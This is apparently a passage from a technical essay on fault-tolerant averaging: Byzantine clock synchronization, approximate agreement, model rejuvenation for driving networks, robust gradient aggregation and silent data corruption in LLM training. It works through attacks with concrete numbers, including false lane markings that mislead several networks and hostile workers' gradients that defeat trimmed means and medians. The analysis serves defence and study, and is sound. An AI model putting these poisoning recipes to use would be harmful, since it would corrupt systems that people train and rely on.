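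A cumulative-sum test limits this attack. After N readings without an alarm, the sum S is at least the total of all the values y − k and at most h, so the average of y is at most k + h/N. With k = 0.5 and the earlier residual standard deviation of 0.61 degrees, the long-run average residual can't exceed about 0.31 degrees, which would move the mean of three networks by about 0.10 degrees. The attacker can still cause short bursts of larger error. At the earlier alarm level of 14.6, a residual of 1.8 degrees can last for five readings, or a quarter of a second.

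An attacker can also make a healthy channel look faulty. If the correct steering angle is 10 degrees and the healthy networks output 9.2 and 10.8, the attacker can output 12.0 so that a voter that averages the closest pair drops 9.2 and steers at 11.4 degrees. If the voter permanently excludes networks it drops often, the attacker may be able to get a healthy one removed.

### Different values for different receivers

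When all outputs go to a single voter, each channel can supply only one value per reading. But in some systems, several computers each collect the outputs and calculate their own average. A hostile or damaged channel can then send different values to different computers.

*Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (Lamport and Melliar-Smith, 1985) studies this problem for computers that must keep their clocks synchronized. In its example, one healthy computer's clock reads 1:00 and another's reads 2:00. A faulty third clock shows 0:00 to the first computer and 3:00 to the second. Each healthy computer sees one clock an hour behind its own and one an hour ahead, so its readings give no basis for moving its clock towards the other healthy one.

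Their interactive convergence algorithm tolerates such faults if there are enough clocks. Each computer reads every clock. If a reading differs from its own by more than G, the largest difference between two healthy clocks, the computer replaces it with its own reading. It then sets its clock to the average.

Ignoring reading errors, two healthy computers use the same value for every healthy clock. For a faulty clock, each uses a value within G of its own clock, and their own clocks differ by at most G, so the two values differ by at most 3G. With f faulty clocks among n, the new averages differ by at most

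(3f/n)G

This is smaller than G only if n is at least 3f + 1. If one clock is faulty, a group of three may not get any closer, while a group of four reduces the gap by at least a quarter.

The same calculation works for steering angles. Suppose three healthy computers hold 9, 10 and 11 degrees, and G is 2. A faulty computer sends 7 to the first and 13 to the third. Their averages are 9.25 and 10.75, so the gap between the first and third computers shrinks from 2 degrees to 1.5.

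Real clocks can't converge completely, because they continue to drift and computers read them with some error. If ε is the reading error and D is how far two healthy clocks can drift apart between adjustments, the clocks stay within roughly

[n/(n − 3f)](2ε + D)

of each other, ignoring the time that the readings take. For one fault, the factor in front is 4 with four clocks and 1.75 with seven.

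As in the earlier example of repeated averaging, the computers can end up agreeing on a wrong value. The stuck node in that example could pull the others only as far as its own value of 13, but a hostile node can keep raising its value. If three healthy computers hold 10 degrees and the hostile one always sends 2 degrees more than they hold, they reach 15 after ten rounds. This matters less for clocks because the adjustments can be tiny compared with the time between them, so the clocks still run at nearly the right rate.

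### Agreement that stays within the healthy range

The approximate agreement algorithm in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), by Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, prevents this shift. It must bring the healthy computers' results within a chosen distance of each other and keep them between the lowest and highest values those computers started with.

In each round, every computer sends its value to all the others. It then discards the f lowest and f highest values it has received. It averages the lowest remaining value and every f-th value after that. With one fault, this is an ordinary trimmed mean.

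In the previous example, the first computer receives 7, 9, 10 and 11, discards 7 and 11, and moves to 9.5. The third receives 9, 10, 11 and 13 and moves to 10.5. The gap between them halves from 2 degrees to 1, and would do so even if the faulty computer had sent 1,000 instead of 13. Five rounds reduce the gap to at most about 0.06 degrees. With seven computers and one fault, each round divides the gap by at least five.

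This version requires 3f + 1 computers and a known limit on delays. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a computer can't tell a failed neighbour from a slow one, so it must proceed after receiving n − f values. Two healthy computers may then use values from different neighbours, and the algorithm needs 5f + 1 computers.

| Situation | For one fault | For two faults | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
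| One voter takes the median | 3 channels | 5 channels | Result within δ of the truth |
| Interactive convergence | 4 computers | 7 computers | Healthy clocks stay close together |
| Approximate agreement, limited delays | 4 computers | 7 computers | Gap at least halves each round, and results stay in the healthy range |
| Approximate agreement, unlimited delays | 6 computers | 11 computers | Same as above |

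Lamport and Melliar-Smith also describe a clock algorithm that needs only 2f + 1 computers because it uses digital signatures, which prevent a faulty computer from altering another's message unnoticed.

Approximate agreement doesn't remove the healthy channels' own errors. If every healthy starting value is within δ of the truth, so is the result, but an attacker can still influence where the result falls within the range of healthy values. These guarantees hold for any numbers, including model outputs, as long as no more than f channels are faulty.

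### Misleading several models through one input

An attacker who alters the shared input can break that condition without controlling any channel. For example, false lane markings on the road can cause errors in every network that receives images of them.

Suppose the correct angle is 10 degrees, and false markings make three networks output 13.0, 13.5 and 14.0. These outputs agree within the tolerance, so the car steers by their mean, 13.5 degrees, without an alarm. The errors only need to be close enough to each other to pass the comparison. If the markings don't affect the first network and it outputs 10.0, the comparison rejects that correct value and the car steers by the mean of the other two, 13.75.

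As with any shared error, adding networks that see the same markings doesn't help. The system needs an outside reference that the attacker hasn't altered, such as a map.

### Renewing models that may be compromised

Wen and colleagues designed their rejuvenation method to counter attacks on the models themselves. They distinguish between healthy models, compromised models that still respond, and models that have stopped responding. The system can easily detect a model that has stopped responding but may miss a compromised one, so it also reloads models at regular intervals without waiting for evidence of a fault. They assume that attackers can't compromise the voter or the reloading mechanism.

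Wen and colleagues first trained AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet on photographs of traffic signs. Changing a single weight in each network reduced its accuracy from 92–96% to 75–77%. They then used these results in a mathematical model of systems with one, two or three networks. In the model, a healthy network became compromised after 1,523 seconds on average, and reloading took half a second.

| Networks | Reliability without periodic renewal | Reliability with renewal every 300 seconds |
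|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two networks do better than three because the voter may skip an answer when they disagree, and a skip doesn't count as an error. The result for three networks is also doubtful, because the formulas give a higher reliability for three compromised networks (0.927) than for two healthy networks and one compromised one (0.882).

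Their driving experiment is more direct. They used three versions of the object detector YOLOv5 in the CARLA simulator, on eight routes, with five runs of about 30 seconds on each route. Random changes to the weights compromised models after 8 seconds on average, and the system renewed one model every 3 seconds. Whenever the voter skipped a decision, the car kept its current speed and steering.

The car collided with another vehicle in 33 of 40 runs without renewal and in none of 40 with it. This is strong evidence that renewal helped in this setting, but zero collisions in 40 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 7%. On one route, with five runs at each renewal interval, the car had no collisions at 3 seconds, one at 5, two at 7 and three at 9. The trend is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Three collisions distributed at random between the 3-second and 9-second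 runs would all fall in the 9-second group one time in 12.

The simulation also made renewal easier than it would be in practice. It favoured compromised models for renewal with a probability of two thirds, but a real system often can't identify them. The injected weights ranged from −100 to 300, so the faults were crude and didn't adapt to the voter. An attacker could also exploit the same weakness again after a reload, which is why Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different model. Neither reloading a model nor replacing it helps against false markings on the road. The voter matched detections instead of averaging them, so the experiment doesn't show how a mean would perform.

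### When the average is a gradient

Averaging is also common when training a model. A *gradient* is a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each of its weights changed slightly. In distributed training, many computers, called workers, each calculate a gradient from different examples, and the system uses the average gradient to update the weights.

Healthy workers produce different gradients because they process different examples. Much of each gradient can be random variation that cancels only in the average, so a comparison between workers has to allow for very large differences.

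In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination of gradients can withstand even one arbitrary worker. Suppose the system calculates Σwᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is a worker's gradient and wᵢ its fixed, nonzero weight. An attacker who controls worker k and wants the result to be U can send

gₖ = (U − the sum of wᵢgᵢ over the other workers)/wₖ

The other workers' contributions then cancel, leaving exactly U. For example, if two healthy workers send 0.2 and 0.4 for one model weight, an attacker can make the mean of the three −1 by sending −3.6. If the average counts the attacker's value less, the attacker just has to send a more extreme number.

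A rule therefore has to reject outliers or limit their effect, for example with a median or trimmed mean. But research from 2019 showed that attackers can defeat robust averages with small shifts that stay within the normal spread. Suppose 80 of 100 workers are healthy, and their gradients for one weight are normally distributed around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1. The 20 hostile workers all send −0.75, only one standard deviation below the correct value. The table gives the approximate average result.

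| Rule | Result | Correct direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.05 | yes |
| Trimmed mean, 20 dropped at each end | −0.06 | no |
| Median | −0.07 | no |

Here the robust rules do worse than the plain mean. The hostile values aren't extreme enough for trimming to remove them all, and all 20 fall on the same side of the median. The attackers can repeat this at every update, so the error accumulates.

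Measuring the distance between whole gradients doesn't necessarily reveal the hostile ones. If the random variation is independent for each weight and the attackers shift every weight by one standard deviation, a hostile gradient is about as far from a healthy one as two healthy gradients are from each other. The hostile gradients can also be identical, which makes them look like an unusually consistent group.

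### Testing updates on data

A system can instead test whether an update makes the model more accurate. Landau, de Pater and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics*, used this approach in a simulated collaboration between six airlines. Each airline trained a shared model on its own data to predict how long aircraft engines would last. Without sharing the data, it sent the new weights to a server, which combined them with the other airlines' weights.

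The standard method, federated averaging, gives more weight to airlines with more training data. A faulty sensor at a large airline can therefore damage the shared model. Landau and colleagues add a test before the averaging. In one version, the server sends every airline's model to all the airlines, and each airline measures the models' errors on data it kept out of training. More accurate models then get more weight.

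Five of the six airlines got better predictions by collaborating than by training alone, and the new methods made the shared model robust to noisy data. Landau and colleagues note that earlier robust methods, including Blanchard's, assume that all participants' data come from the same distribution. Airlines fly different routes, so their models can differ even when none is faulty.

The experiment involved noisy data, not hostile airlines. An attacker could report false errors for competitors' models or send a model that does well on the test data but fails in rare cases. False reports are easier to limit, for example by using the median of the reported errors.

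### Wrong calculations without an error message

A worker can also send wrong gradients by accident. In *silent data corruption*, a hardware defect produces a wrong result without causing a crash or an error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

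Ma and colleagues obtained 15 defective servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, each with several machine-learning chips. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same language model on both, with the same data and the same order of calculations. All the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

Individual numbers were sometimes wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the effect on the whole gradient was small. When the researchers reset the defective node to the correct weights after every step, the worst gradient error was 5.1% of the correct gradient's length. Without resets, the weights gradually drifted from the healthy node's, while the training loss (the error that developers usually monitor) stayed nearly identical. One node caused no difference until step 450, but then its weights quickly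 drifted too.

The drift wasn't necessarily harmful. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most defective nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's. Shuffling the training data differently would have changed the answers at least as much. But on one node the loss jumped near the end of training, and the final model got every question in one task wrong.

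These experiments used one node at a time, so they didn't measure the effect of averaging gradients from many nodes. A rough calculation suggests that the error would be very hard to see. If random variation dominates, two healthy workers' gradients differ by about 1.4 times the length of either one. A 5.1% error in an unrelated direction changes that distance by less than 0.1%. In the average of 100 workers, the error is at most about 0.5% of the averaged gradient's length. But if the defect pushes the weights in a consistent direction, this small error can add up over many updates.

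*LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that small errors from permanent or intermittent defects can accumulate over billions of updates. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that a large immediate error isn't always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates. It protects training by adjusting the scale of the numbers used to calculate gradients. With occasional faults, the protected training gave results close to those of fault-free training, and with frequent faults it still converged where unprotected training failed.

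Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for signs of a harmful update and recompute the latest training step when they find one. This limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The method is best suited to sudden errors, because a slow drift like the one Ma and colleagues observed may give no such sign. Recomputing on a chip with a permanent defect may also repeat the error.

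### Repeating the same calculation

If two healthy devices process the same examples with the same weights and the same order of calculations, their results should match exactly. The tolerance can then be zero, so comparing the results reveals an error of 5.1%, or even one wrong bit.

Ma and colleagues propose a *shadow replica*, an additional worker that repeats one other worker's calculation at each step and compares the two gradients before the system averages them. With 1,000 workers, this adds about 0.1% to the hardware, whereas duplicating every calculation would double the computation. If the replica checks the workers in turn, it takes at most 1,000 steps to find one that is always wrong. If a worker is wrong on only 1% of steps, finding it takes about 100,000 steps on average, and until then all its wrong gradients enter the mean.

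After a mismatch, the system has to repeat the calculation on a third device to find out which device is faulty. Using checksums to verify matrix multiplications takes less computation, but it didn't detect the errors reliably in Ma and colleagues' tests.

Checking can also make a defect harder to reproduce. One node rarely made errors when the researchers compared its results after every part of a layer, but it made errors at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy. A suspect device may therefore pass a light test and fail again under the full load of training.
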